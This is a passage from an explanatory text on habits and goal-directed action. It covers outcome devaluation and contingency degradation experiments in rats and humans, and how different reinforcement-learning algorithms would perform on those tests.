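Rescorla objected that incentive learning isn't always necessary. In experiments in the early 1990s, rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. They then became ill once after eating one of the foods. Even without tasting either food again, they did less of the action that had produced the food that had preceded the illness.

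The two sets of results may differ because of a small difference in equipment. Balleine and Dickinson's rats had to push open a panel to reach the food, so the lever press was only the first of two steps. After the illness, they pushed the panel less even without tasting the food again. Rescorla's apparatus had no panel. In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (2005), Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson therefore trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately after a session with sugar water, and eight received it six hours later. The next day, in extinction, the immediate group did less of the second action than the delayed group, but just as much of the first. In a second experiment, another taste of the sugar water reduced the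 first action but had no further effect on the second.

Two steps of the same short routine can give opposite results in the same test. Balleine and colleagues suggest that a cue-driven reaction to the food controls the step closest to it, while the earlier step depends on the value the rat has learned by tasting the food. An experimenter who measured only the earlier step, in rats that had not had another taste of the sugar water, might have called that step a habit, even though it changed as soon as rats tasted the sugar water again.

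### Trying to overtrain people

In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the overtraining effect in people. Their 31 participants trained for either one day or three, pressing keys for M&M's or Fritos when certain patterns appeared on a screen. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and took an extinction test. The three-day group kept pressing for the snack they no longer enjoyed, while the one-day group pressed less for it.

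De Wit and colleagues failed to produce a similar effect in five attempts, the last two of which closely copied Tricomi's procedure. The Bayes factor in the table is the probability of the results if the amount of training makes no difference to the effect of devaluation, divided by their probability if it does. A value below 1 favours a difference.

| Task | People | Amounts of training compared | Bayes factor |
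|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | 1.8 |
| Pressing pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | 0.7 |
| Pressing keys for coins worth points | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | 4.0 |
| Pressing keys for M&M's and Fritos | 64 | about 1,900 or 8,600 presses | 4.0 |
| Pressing keys for M&M's and popcorn | 51 | about 2,100 or 11,400 presses | 3.7 |

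In the shock experiment, a cue on the left of the screen meant a shock to the left wrist unless the person pressed the left pedal in time. A cue on the right worked the same way for the right wrist and pedal. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the person they had done so. Responses to that side's cue fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other side. People who had 33 trials per cue behaved much like those who had two.

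The noise experiment is the least clear of the five. Its Bayes factor slightly favours an effect of training, but the results do not follow the expected pattern, because the group with the most training was, if anything, more sensitive to devaluation than the group with half as much.

The snack experiments were the closest to the original. In the Fritos experiment, people who trained for one day pressed 0.42 times a second more in the test than in training for the snack they still wanted. They pressed 0.24 times a second less for the snack they no longer wanted, so the gap between the two changes was 0.66. If more training had built a habit, the gap should have shrunk, but after three days it was 0.84. In the popcorn experiment, the gap was 1.41 after one day and 1.39 after three.

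These failures do not show that people have no habits. De Wit and colleagues point out that Tricomi's participants lay in a noisy brain scanner, which may have made it harder to think about what they were doing. De Wit's own participants also heard every day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want more snacks, whereas Tricomi's three-day group had heard this only on the first day. Three days may also be too short, since people in a diary study of everyday life took 66 days on average to form a habit. There is also evidence of habits outside the laboratory. In one field experiment, people who said they usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn there than others did, but not in a meeting room.

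Others have since had the same difficulty. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* describes experiments in which repetition made people feel that they were responding more automatically, but did not make their responses less sensitive to a change in the outcome's value. Two other groups repeated Tricomi's design and also found no effect of training. They suggested that most people in such experiments reach their maximum level of habit within the first day, so further training would not strengthen it.

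*The evaluation of devaluation* offers a nearly opposite explanation. Experimenters can't force people to eat, and someone may stop early out of embarrassment while still liking M&M's. Continuing to press for them is then a sensible choice that looks like a habit. The researchers replaced the snacks with money to avoid this problem and again found that more training made no difference. Persistent pressing after both short and long training could mean either that everyone has a habit or that nobody's snack really lost its value.

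### Habit as what is left over

In this test, experimenters infer habit when they find no sign of goal-directed action. Watson and colleagues object that an animal may fail the test because it is confused, or because it has noticed that the food has stopped and is trying things out. A small study can also miss a real difference between groups.

An average can also make a group look goal-directed when most of its members do not. In one of the studies that repeated Tricomi's design, about a third of the participants pressed much more for the snack they still wanted, while about two thirds pressed roughly equally for both snacks. The average difference was still statistically significant, so the group counted as goal-directed by the usual standard.

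Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, argue that researchers need positive evidence of habit, namely that a particular situation triggers a particular response. They trained 20 rats with two levers that both produced the same sugar pellets. One lever worked while a clicker sounded and a light flashed, and the other worked during a steady noise and light. They then gave half the rats an aversion to the pellets. In a test where neither lever produced pellets, these rats pressed as much as the controls, and both groups mostly pressed the lever that matched the signal. When the levers produced pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less.

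The rats kept choosing the matching lever, which confused rats would not have done. But a rat that wanted pellets and knew which lever delivered them during each signal would also have chosen it, so the choice is evidence of habit only in combination with the lack of a devaluation effect. That finding still rests on seeing no difference between two groups of ten.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence. Late in training, Turner and Balleine made one of the signals less reliable, so that its lever delivered pellets only half the times the signal appeared. After devaluation, the rats pressed less on that lever but not on the one with the reliable signal. Because the same rats had the same aversion to the same pellets in both cases, neither a weak aversion nor general confusion can easily explain the difference.

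## Contingency degradation: breaking the link between action and outcome

In contingency degradation, food starts to arrive as often when a rat leaves the lever alone as when it presses. The rat still wants food, but pressing no longer makes a difference, so a rat that presses in order to get food should slow down. A rat that presses out of habit may carry on, because the lever is still there and food still follows its presses as often as before.

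### Measuring what an action changes

The contingency between an action and an outcome is the difference the action makes to the outcome's probability. Coutureau, Esclassan and colleagues (2012), in *The Role of the Rat Medial Prefrontal Cortex in Adapting to Changes*, give the usual definition, which psychologists often write as ΔP:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

ΔP is the probability of the outcome when the animal acts minus its probability when the animal does not. It is 1 if the outcome always follows the action and never occurs without it, 0 if the action makes no difference, and negative if the action makes the outcome less likely.

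Suppose a pellet arrives with probability 0.05 in any second in which the rat presses, and never in the other seconds. ΔP is then 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. A rat that presses in 20 seconds of every minute averages one pellet a minute, and a rat that presses in all 60 averages three. If the experimenter raises the probability in the other seconds to 0.05, a press still brings a pellet one time in 20, but ΔP falls to 0.05 − 0.05 = 0 and the rat averages three pellets a minute whatever it does.

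That last fact makes the test useful. On the early theorists' habit account, it does not matter whether a response caused the food or merely came just before it. B. F. Skinner reported in 1948 that pigeons fed every 15 seconds, regardless of what they did, developed odd repeated movements, and explained these as chance pairings of a movement with food. On this view, a rat should keep pressing after degradation, since its presses pay as often as they ever did. (Skinner's own evidence did not hold up well. Scott (1982), in *A Model of Response-Reinforcer Contingency*, describes a 1971 repetition in which the pigeons ended up pecking before each feeding, although early in training other behaviours had come just before the food more often.)

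### Hammond's rats

Hammond (1980), in *The Effect of Contingency upon the Appetitive Conditioning of Free-Operant Behavior*, ran this test on rats with the probabilities in the example. Each session was divided into one-second units, with no signal to mark them. When Hammond raised the probability of the outcome in a second without a press from 0 to 0.05, all the rats pressed much less, although they did not stop. The outcome was still as likely after a press as it had been before the change, so a loss of reward for pressing cannot explain the decline.

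Hammond also tested a partial change. Two groups learned to press when the probability of reward was about 0.12 after a press and 0 otherwise. Hammond then raised the probability of reward without a press to 0.08 for one group, which left a small advantage to pressing, and removed the advantage completely for the other. The second group slowed down more, but Scott notes that the two groups' pressing rates overlapped considerably.

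ΔP describes what the experimenter arranged, which may differ from what the rat experienced. A rat that pressed every second would never find out that the outcome also came without pressing. It is also unclear what counts as not acting. Hammond asked whether a rat that pauses for five seconds has really made five separate choices not to press.

A bigger problem is that degradation makes outcomes more frequent. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, point out that a rat needs time to fetch and eat free food, which could reduce its pressing even if it hadn't noticed any change in the link between pressing and food. The rat might also press less because it gets full sooner.

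The frequency of an outcome can affect behaviour on its own. In a 1975 experiment that Scott describes, rats learned to press a lever to avoid electric shocks, and the experimenters then gave shocks regardless of pressing. Half the rats stopped pressing, but the others continued and pressed more when shocks were more frequent, although ΔP was zero throughout.

An experimenter can keep the amount of food constant only by making presses produce food less often. The rat that pressed in 20 seconds of each minute was earning one pellet a minute. To give it one pellet a minute regardless of what it does, the experimenter has to set the probability of a pellet to 1 in 60 in every second, with or without a press. A press then produces food only a third as often as before, and that alone might weaken a habit.

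### Degrading one action out of two

A better solution is to give the rat two actions with different outcomes and make only one outcome free. *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning* (Blaisdell, 2017) describes a 1986 experiment by Colwill and Rescorla in which rats could press a lever or pull a chain. One action produced sugar water and the other food pellets. Once the rats were responding steadily, the experimenters also delivered one of the two outcomes for free. The rats did less of the action that earned the free outcome and kept up the other. Dickinson and Mulatero reported the same kind of selective decline in 1989.

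Free pellets can interrupt either action, and a full rat should lose interest in both, so neither distraction nor general fullness can explain why only one action declined. In some experiments, free food reduced both actions, but the action that earned the same food declined more. Distraction or fullness may explain the part of the decline that the two actions share.

The rat could still have grown tired of pellets in particular, which would devalue them by accident. As a precaution, experimenters usually measure both actions again later, when the rat is hungry and no food is available.

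Balleine and Dickinson made a related comparison in 1998. According to Perez and Dickinson, hungry rats first learned to press a lever that delivered food with probability 0.05 per press, and were then given free food with probability 0.05 in every second without a press. The rats pressed less when the free food was the same as the lever's food than when it was different. When it was different, pressing no longer affected how often the rats ate, but still affected what they ate.

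### Extinction and omission

Experimenters can also stop delivering the outcome (extinction) or make the action cancel an outcome that would otherwise have come (omission). The table compares these arrangements using the probabilities from the example.

| Arrangement | Probability with a press | Probability without a press | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Degradation | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
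| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Omission | 0 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Extinction and degradation have the same ΔP, but food stops following the press only in extinction. A habit reinforced by food should fade when the food stops, so both habits and goal-directed actions decline in extinction. In degradation, food still follows the press, and only the advantage of pressing over not pressing is removed.

Omission gives the animal a reason to hold back, because each press prevents food it would otherwise get. Hammond moved one group of rats from the arrangement in the table's first row to the one in its last, and they slowed down much more than rats moved to a ΔP of zero. However, food never follows a press in omission, so a habit should fade too, which makes persistence more informative than decline.

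In 1979, Holland found that rats learned to approach a food tray during a tone that came before food, and persisted even though approaching the tray cancelled the food. Blaisdell classes the approach as a Pavlovian response, meaning a reaction to a signal for food that does not depend on its consequences. Anyone watching, though, would have thought the rats were going to the tray to get food.

*Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* describes mice that pressed a lever to have a laser stimulate brain cells involved in learning from reward. In an omission test, the stimulation came every 10 seconds if a mouse did not press, and a press delayed it by 15 seconds. All the mice soon pressed less. But they had also immediately slowed their pressing in an extinction session, when pressing brought no stimulation, so the omission result does not show that they had learned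 that pressing delayed the stimulation.

### What the test adds to devaluation

*Actions and Habits (2018)* describes goal-directed action as depending on a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action causes it. Devaluation changes the desire while the lever keeps working as it did in training. Degradation instead changes whether the belief is true, without making the food less valuable.

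Each test can therefore reveal a failure that the other would miss. A gardener who keeps watering a lawn that builders will dig up tomorrow ignores the outcome's value, while one who waters in the rain ignores whether watering makes a difference.

The tests also differ in when the animal has to learn. A devaluation test without food relies on what the rat already knows, but during degradation the rat has to learn, by receiving free food, that it no longer needs to act to get it. Degradation therefore tests whether the animal updates its behaviour when the effects of an action change.

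One objection is that a rat could press less without ever having known that its presses produced pellets. If it gets pellets while sitting still, it may learn to find sitting still more attractive and do that instead of pressing.

Balleine and Dickinson's comparison is the best answer to the objection that the rats learned only that waiting also brings food. The rats slowed down more when the free food matched the food they were pressing for, so they must have connected pressing with that particular food. Otherwise, free food of either kind should have slowed them equally, provided they liked both foods equally.

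Other controls deal with simpler explanations. In *Adolescent obesity induces sex-specific alterations of action control*, the researchers let half the mice keep earning pellets and gave the other half pellets at random times, on the same average schedule, whatever they did. Comparing the two halves accounts for the effects of seven more days in the chamber. The researchers tested all the mice 24 hours later without pellets, so no mouse could be busy eating.

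In *The Effects of Methylphenidate on Goal-directed Behavior in a Rat Model*, rats chose between two levers in a test without food, after the experimenters had degraded the contingency of one lever. The 17 rats of one strain pressed the other lever significantly more. The 11 rats of a second strain, which researchers use as a model of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, showed no significant preference. Such a test shows that the change in behaviour outlasts the free food, but it cannot by itself show what kind of learning produced it.

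### When the tests disagree

Watson and colleagues call insensitivity to devaluation and insensitivity to degradation the two hallmarks of habit, but note that most researchers test only devaluation. Omitting the degradation test would matter little if a single habit system controlled the whole action, because an animal would then be insensitive to both or to neither.

The two tests sometimes give the same result. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, degradation did not change how much rats pressed in tests without food. The experimenters later gave some of the same rats an aversion to the food, and this did not reduce their pressing either.

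In a 2009 experiment, Naneix and colleagues destroyed the fibres that carry dopamine to the prelimbic cortex, a small part of the rat's frontal cortex. The rats still pressed less for a devalued food, but they did not press less when degradation made pressing pointless. They therefore counted as goal-directed on the devaluation test but habitual on the degradation test. Adjusting to an outcome's value and adjusting to an action's effects seem to depend on partly separate brain processes, so damage to one can look like habit on only one of the tests.

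Degradation and omission tests can also give different results. Coutureau and colleagues damaged a larger part of the frontal cortex, including the prelimbic area, in some rats and left it intact in others. All the rats learned to press a lever for pellets, at about 13 to 16 presses a minute. The experimenters then paired them. One rat in each pair got a pellet whenever it had gone 20 seconds without pressing. Its partner got a pellet at the same moments, whatever it was doing.

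The intact rats slowed down both when pressing cancelled food and when food came regardless of pressing. The rats with brain damage slowed down in the first condition, but not significantly in the second. The difference was still there the next day in a test without food. Rats that pressed less did not consistently visit the food tray more, so waiting at the tray does not explain the results.

These results are compatible with a single habit process. In omission, at least 20 seconds always passed between a press and the next pellet, so no pellet came soon enough after a press to sustain a habit. When food came regardless of pressing, some pellets happened to arrive just after a press and could have sustained it. A second experiment supports this reading. The experimenters gradually increased the delay between a press and its pellet, and by two seconds both damaged and intact rats were pressing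 less than half as often. The damaged rats could evidently tell when food no longer closely followed a press. Coutureau and colleagues suggest that these rats had lost the ability to weigh earned food against free food.

The intact rats slowed down when food became free, even though they had trained on an interval schedule. In the 1983 experiment by Dickinson and two colleagues, such a schedule left rats insensitive to devaluation after little training. Healthy rats might therefore pass a degradation test and fail a devaluation test, but Coutureau and colleagues did not give these rats the latter. Part of the slowdown may also have occurred because pellets arrived rarely at the start of the new arrangement.

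In an earlier study with almost the same procedure, Yin and colleagues found that intact rats pressed equally in the omission and free-food conditions. They took this as a sign of habit, since the rats seemed not to notice whether pressing cancelled food or merely had no effect. Coutureau and colleagues object that their own intact rats also pressed equally, but because they had slowed down in both conditions. Equal pressing can come either from rats that ignore what their presses do or from rats that now press less in both conditions, so an experimenter also has to compare each group with its own earlier rate.

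## What different learning algorithms do under the tests

Nobody knows exactly how a rat learns, so psychologists had to infer the process from its behaviour. Programmers know an artificial agent's learning algorithm, so they can work out in advance what the agent should do in each test. According to Drummond and Niv (2024), behaviour based on expected outcomes, as in Tolman's theory, should be sensitive to both tests, and habits of the kind Edward Thorndike described should be sensitive to neither. Some algorithms, however, pass one test and fail the other.

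### Two levers and two foods

Suppose an agent can press a left lever for food A or a right lever for food B. Eating food A earns a reward of 1.0 and eating food B earns 0.8. After training, the experimenter takes the agent to a room without levers and makes food A worth 0. The agent then returns to the levers for an extinction test.

A Q-learning agent stores numbers called cached values, so named because the agent looks them up when it chooses instead of calculating them then. Pressing and eating are separate steps, so this agent needs four numbers, which all start at 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that each update closes half the gap between a number and its target, with no discount for delay. The target for eating is the reward. Pressing earns nothing by itself, so its target is the number stored for eating the food it brings.

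The first left press changes nothing, because the number for eating food A is still 0. Eating then raises that number to 0.5. On the second round, the number for pressing left rises to 0.25 and the number for eating to 0.75. The number for pressing left reaches 0.5 on the third round and 0.69 on the fourth, always staying below the number for eating. Jensen describes the same gradual spread of value from a reward back to the steps before it. With enough training, the numbers settle at the values in the middle column.

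| Action | Stored value after training | Stored value after devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Press the left lever | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Press the right lever | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Eat food A | 1.0 | 0 |
| Eat food B | 0.8 | 0.8 |

In the other room, the agent repeatedly eats food A for no reward, and the number for eating it falls towards 0. Each update changes only the number for the action just taken, so the numbers for pressing the levers stay at 1.0 for left and 0.8 for right. When the agent returns to the levers, it therefore presses left to get food A, even though it has learned that eating food A no longer brings a reward.

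What the agent does next depends on whether it is still learning. If it is, the first press brings no food, the left lever's number drops to 0.5, and the agent moves to the right lever. An agent whose food A had kept its value would do the same, so only the first press, or a comparison with such a control agent, is informative. If learning is frozen, the agent presses left throughout the test. *A single reinforcement learning model to unify habit formation and Pavlovian-instrumental interaction* stops all learning after training in a simulation, then compares tests with and without devaluation.

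A model-based agent stores different things: that the left lever brings food A, that the right lever brings food B, and what each food is worth. It works out the value of a press only when it has to choose:

value of left = P(food A | left) × worth of food A = 1 × 1.0 = 1.0

Devaluation changes one entry, the value of food A. The same calculation now gives 1 × 0 = 0 for the left lever and 0.8 for the right, so the agent presses right on its first choice, even though pressing left has never led to a bad outcome.

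Many agents choose with some randomness. A common rule makes the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × value), where a larger β makes choices more consistent. With β = 5, both agents press left 73% of the time before devaluation. Afterwards, the cached-value agent still presses left 73% of the time, while the model-based agent does so less than 2% of the time.

A policy-gradient agent with a separate entry for every state would fail like the Q-learner, since nothing that happens in the other room changes its entry for the levers. In a neural network, states share weights, so training in one room can change what the agent does in another, for better or worse, even if the agent has not learned what the levers produce.

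### When food becomes free

Degradation gives a different result. Suppose, as with Hammond's rats, that a pellet worth 1 arrives with probability 0.05 in a second with a press and never in a second without one. A Q-learner that counts only the pellets from that second learns a value of 0.05 for pressing and 0 for waiting. When pellets become equally likely without a press, the value of waiting rises to 0.05 too. The agent then has no reason to prefer pressing, and would stop if pressing took even slight effort.

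A learner that fails the devaluation test can pass the degradation test, as long as it is still learning and sometimes waits. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) lists degradation among the changes to which model-free learning is insensitive, because such a learner can't adjust without further experience of the actions concerned. But in an ordinary degradation experiment the animal gets hours of that experience, so a decline in pressing is weaker evidence of planning than a decline after devaluation.

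Cached values are worse at explaining Balleine and Dickinson's finding that free food slowed rats more when it was the same food that the lever produced. A cached value doesn't record which food it came from, so free food of either kind should slow the agent equally. A planner that adds up the worth of its foods would also need to value variety to match the rats, for instance because it tires of eating one thing.

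### Storing where actions lead apart from what that is worth

The successor representation lies between caching and planning. For every state, the agent stores how much time it expects to spend in each other state later on, and it keeps the rewards of those states in a separate list. Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, give the equations, which in a slightly expanded form are:

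M(s, x) = E[1(s₁ = x) + γ 1(s₂ = x) + γ² 1(s₃ = x) + … | s₀ = s]

V(s) = Σₓ M(s, x) R(x)

The term 1(s₁ = x) equals 1 if the agent is in state x after one step and 0 otherwise, and E averages over the possible futures. M is therefore the expected number of visits to x, with later visits counting for less. To get the value V of a state, the agent multiplies the count for each x by the reward R at x and adds up the results, without having to simulate the steps in between.

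Carvalho and colleagues describe an experiment by Ida Momennejad and colleagues that shows where this works and where it fails. Human participants learned two routes. State 1 led to state 3 and then to state 5, which paid $10. State 2 led to state 4 and then to state 6, which paid $1. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the stored count for reaching state 5 from state 1 is 0.9. State 1 is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and state 2 is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

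The participants next started from the middle of each route, at states 3 and 4, after the task had changed. For some, the payments had swapped, so state 5 paid $1 and state 6 paid $10. A learner with a successor representation updates its list of rewards, recalculates the value of state 1 as 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and state 2 as 0.9 × 10 = 9, and correctly prefers state 2.

For others, the payments stayed the same but the connections were swapped, so that state 3 led to state 6 and state 4 to state 5. State 2 is again the better start. But the learner has not passed through states 1 and 2 since the change, so it still stores a count of 0.9 for reaching state 5 from state 1. It therefore values state 1 at 9 and wrongly chooses it. A model-based learner chooses correctly in both cases because it follows the steps one by one, while a learner that caches only the values of the starting states fails in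 both.

People adjusted to both changes but did significantly better when the payments had changed. That suggests a mixture of planning and stored predictions. But a pure planner could also produce this gap if it learned new payments faster than new connections. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* simulates such a planner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for transitions.

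Momennejad's group tested this explanation with a change of reward that an agent using stored predictions should handle badly. The counts in M depend on the agent's habits of movement. If an agent always goes from a corridor into a room with $10, and never into a room with $1, its count for the second room is 0. When the second room's payment rises to $50, the agent still values the corridor at 0.9 × 10 = 9, though it could now be worth 0.9 × 50 = 45. People did about as badly with these changes as with changed connections. A planner that was merely slow to learn connections should have coped with them, because only the payments had changed.

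An agent can therefore pass a devaluation test without a step-by-step model of its world. It still has to connect the lever with a particular food, so passing is still good evidence against a bare habit. Whether the agent has such a model matters more for predicting what it does when new routes open. A berry picker trained with the gate shut would store a count of 0 for reaching the button on the counter. Even if it valued a rise of the counter above everything else, it would not go to the button until it had some experience of the open gate.

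Replay can make these algorithms harder to tell apart. Between trials, some agents rehearse remembered steps and update their stored numbers as if the steps had just happened. If the Q-learner rehearsed "press left, get food A" after the devaluation, its number for pressing left would fall from 1.0 to 0.5, and it would switch levers without planning. Russek and colleagues show that replay can also correct a successor representation after the connections change. If an experimenter leaves a learning agent running between devaluation and test, the result may reflect replay.

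### Habits from repetition alone

The Q-learner's habit still depends on reward, since reward set the numbers it looks up. Kevin Miller, Amitai Shenhav and Elliot Ludvig argue in *Habits without values* that this is the wrong picture of a habit. On their account an action grows stronger in a situation simply because the animal keeps doing it there. A simple rule of this kind uses a strength H for each action in each situation:

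for the action taken: H ← H + α (1 − H)

for every other action: H ← H − α H

With α at 0.1, twenty left presses in a row raise the strength of pressing left from 0 to 0.88. The rule doesn't include reward, which matters only indirectly, through whatever other process first made the agent press left. A network trained to copy recorded actions learns in a similar way, since its training doesn't depend on how well those actions turned out.

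*Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, combines a value-based system with a value-free habit system, using a changing weight to set how much each contributes. Q-learning and planning both count as goal-directed in this account, because both choose by expected value. In the paper's simulation, action A is rewarded half the time and action B never is, until the chances swap after 1,000 trials. The value-based system soon favors B. The habit system keeps strengthening A as long as the agent mostly chooses A, and favors B only long after the swap. Because the habit system learns from every action, whichever system chose it, a deliberate choice repeated often enough becomes a habit.

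The table compares the four kinds of learner. In the devaluation and connection columns, the agent learns of the change while it is away from its starting point, and the entry describes its first choice afterwards, without replay. In the middle column, the agent stays at the lever and keeps learning.

| Learner | Food A loses its value | Food becomes free | Later connections change |
|---|---|---|---|
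| Value-free habit | Still presses left | Keeps pressing | Keeps its old choice |
| Cached values | Still presses left | Slows with experience | Keeps its old choice |
| Successor representation | Presses right | Slows with experience | Keeps its old choice |
| Model-based | Presses right | Slows with experience | Changes its choice |

Only degradation distinguishes a value-free habit from a cached value. Some rats have ignored both devaluation and degradation, which fits the value-free account better. The evidence in people is thinner. In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) used a version of the degradation test in which responding prevented the reward, but it did not reveal the habits they were trying to train.

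Adams's results with rats are hard to reconcile with the idea that repetition alone is enough to form a habit. Among rats that had pressed the lever equally few times, only those that had eaten many free pellets ignored devaluation. The value-free account better explains the common observation that people and animals tend to repeat their last choice whether or not it was rewarded.

### Why a brain might use both

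*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) explains why a brain might use both planning and cached values, even though a brain that could plan without limit would need only planning. Planning makes good use of experience, because a single discovery about a food immediately affects every plan that leads to it. But the shortcuts that keep long plans manageable, such as ignoring some branches, introduce errors. Looking up a cached value avoids these errors, but the value may be out of date because each experience passes new information back by only one step.

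Their model runs the two systems side by side and tracks the uncertainty in each system's estimate of an action's value. The agent uses the less uncertain estimate. If planning puts an action's value at 0.8, give or take 0.2, and the cache puts it at 0.75, give or take 0.05, the agent uses 0.75. Both estimates always keep some uncertainty, because the model allows for changes in the world by giving old experience less and less weight.

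Daw and colleagues simulated a rat that presses a lever and then goes to a food tray. Early in training, planning was more certain than the cache, so devaluing the food reduced pressing. After long training, the cache controlled the lever press, and devaluation no longer affected it. Planning still controlled the visit to the tray, which is one step nearer the food and so leaves less room for calculation errors. When two actions earned two different foods, the simulated rat had less experience with each. The slow-learning cache never became as certain as planning, so devaluation reduced pressing even after extensive training.

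This matches both Adams's overtraining effect with one lever and its absence in Colwill and Rescorla's rats, which had several actions to choose from. It fits the human results less well, because Tricomi's group found an overtraining effect in people who could earn two snacks, where the model suggests there would be none.

Daw, Niv and Dayan also use the model to offer a new explanation of why some rats must taste a food again before its devaluation affects their pressing. They suggest that the taste makes the planning system more certain of the food's new value, which it already has, and so lets it regain control from the caching system. Balleine and Dickinson thought the taste taught the animal the new value. If Daw, Niv and Dayan are right, animals with a damaged caching system should not need the extra taste.

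Some artificial agents combine the two systems differently, by searching a few steps ahead and then relying on stored values. Whether such an agent passes a devaluation test can depend on how far it starts from the food. If it looks three steps ahead, it should react when a food two steps away is devalued. If the food is ten steps away, the agent keeps heading for it, because the stored value at the edge of the search still includes the food's old worth.

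### A test on every trial

A devaluation experiment usually changes a value once and yields one short test. Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task that produces new evidence on almost every trial. Each of 17 people made about 200 pairs of choices. The first choice in each pair was between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A led to second-step state a on 70% of trials and state b on the other 30%. For B, these odds were reversed. In either state, the person then chose between two options whose chances of paying money drifted slowly.

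Suppose someone chooses A, lands in state b by a rare transition, and wins. Simple reinforcement makes A more attractive because A came before the win. A planner instead raises its estimate of the value of b, which B usually reaches. If that estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6 while the estimate for a stays at 0.5, A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57, so the planner should switch to B.

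| Last trial | Simple reinforcement favours | Planning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | Staying | Staying |
| Common transition, no win | Switching | Switching |
| Rare transition, win | Staying | Switching |
| Rare transition, no win | Switching | Staying |

People's choices showed both patterns. People were more likely to repeat a first choice that had led to a win, but the effect also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixed the two strategies, the median weight was 39% for planning and 61% for model-free learning. In brain scans, activity in the ventral striatum, a region researchers had linked to model-free learning, reflected both kinds of value, so the scans gave no sign of two separate systems. Miller and colleagues count this overlap as support for grouping planning with model-free learning and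 looking for habits elsewhere.

The two-step task and the devaluation test seem to measure related things. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, had 90 people play the two-step task online as two games, one for gold coins and one for silver. After 200 trials they announced that the container for one kind of coin was full, which made further coins of that kind worthless. Every choice still cost one cent, and the screen no longer showed what a choice had won. People who had planned more during the games were better at avoiding the worthless coins. The strength of their tendency to repeat winning choices made no difference. People who fail a devaluation test may therefore have weak planning rather than strong habits.

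### Habits that look like plans

The stay-or-switch pattern is weaker evidence of planning than it first appears. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) shows that an agent can produce it with fixed responses, if those responses depend on enough information.

In a simplified version of the task, each second-step state offers a single option. At any time, one state gives a reward on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities occasionally swap. One simulated agent treats the last trial as one of four cues, depending on whether it was in state a or b and whether it was rewarded. Ordinary model-free learning then finds the best response to each cue. The agent learns to choose A after a reward in a, B after a reward in b, and, after no reward in either state, the action that usually leads to the other state.

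If this agent chooses A, lands in b by a rare transition and wins, it chooses B next, as a planner would. It has learned only that choosing B after a win in b tends to be rewarded, not that B leads to b. A second simulated agent uses its wins and losses to keep estimating which state currently yields more reward, and has one fixed response for each estimate. It also behaves very much like a planner. Both agents win more often than one that learns by simple reinforcement, so an animal or program trained for a long time has a reason to adopt such strategies.

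In the simplified task, even reinforcement without planning can look like planning under the most basic analysis. An agent that strongly prefers the better action before a trial begins is more likely to get a common transition followed by a win, and the same preference makes it likely to repeat the action afterwards. Controlling for whether each choice was correct removes this error, but it doesn't identify the agents that use the last trial as a cue.

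Changing the transitions during the experiment better distinguishes planning from learned habits. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* occasionally reversed them, so that A began to lead mostly to b. The habit "after a win in a, choose A" then takes the agent to the wrong place, while a planner only has to update its model.

With enough practice, an agent could learn to treat even reversals as part of the cue. The transitions can be arranged in two ways and the better reward can be in two places, so an agent could learn one response for each of the four combinations. A neural network with a memory of recent trials, like those researchers have since trained on this task, might well do so. A safer test is to introduce a change that never occurred in training and score the first choice after it. Devaluation has the same weakness if an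 experimenter repeats it often. After fifty repetitions, an agent can learn to press the other lever whenever it has just come from the room with the bad food.

The original task also gives an agent little reason to plan. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, a planner won on 55.7% of trials and simple reinforcement on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports no benefit from planning in this task. In the simplified task, the planner won on 64.9% of trials and simple reinforcement on 59.4%. An agent trained on the original task might therefore fail to plan because planning brought no extra reward, even if it could have learned to plan on a different task.

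An agent that plans can also look habitual. Dezfouli, Lingawi and Balleine (2014), in *Habits as action sequences*, suggest that practice joins single actions into sequences, which the agent then evaluates as wholes. The agent may plan carefully among sequences and still miss a change in the value of something inside one of them. In their version of the two-step task, 15 people often repeated a rewarded pair of choices, making the same second choice even when the first had led to a different state. They seem to have made the second choice before seeing which state they had reached.

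### Knowing what follows and wanting it

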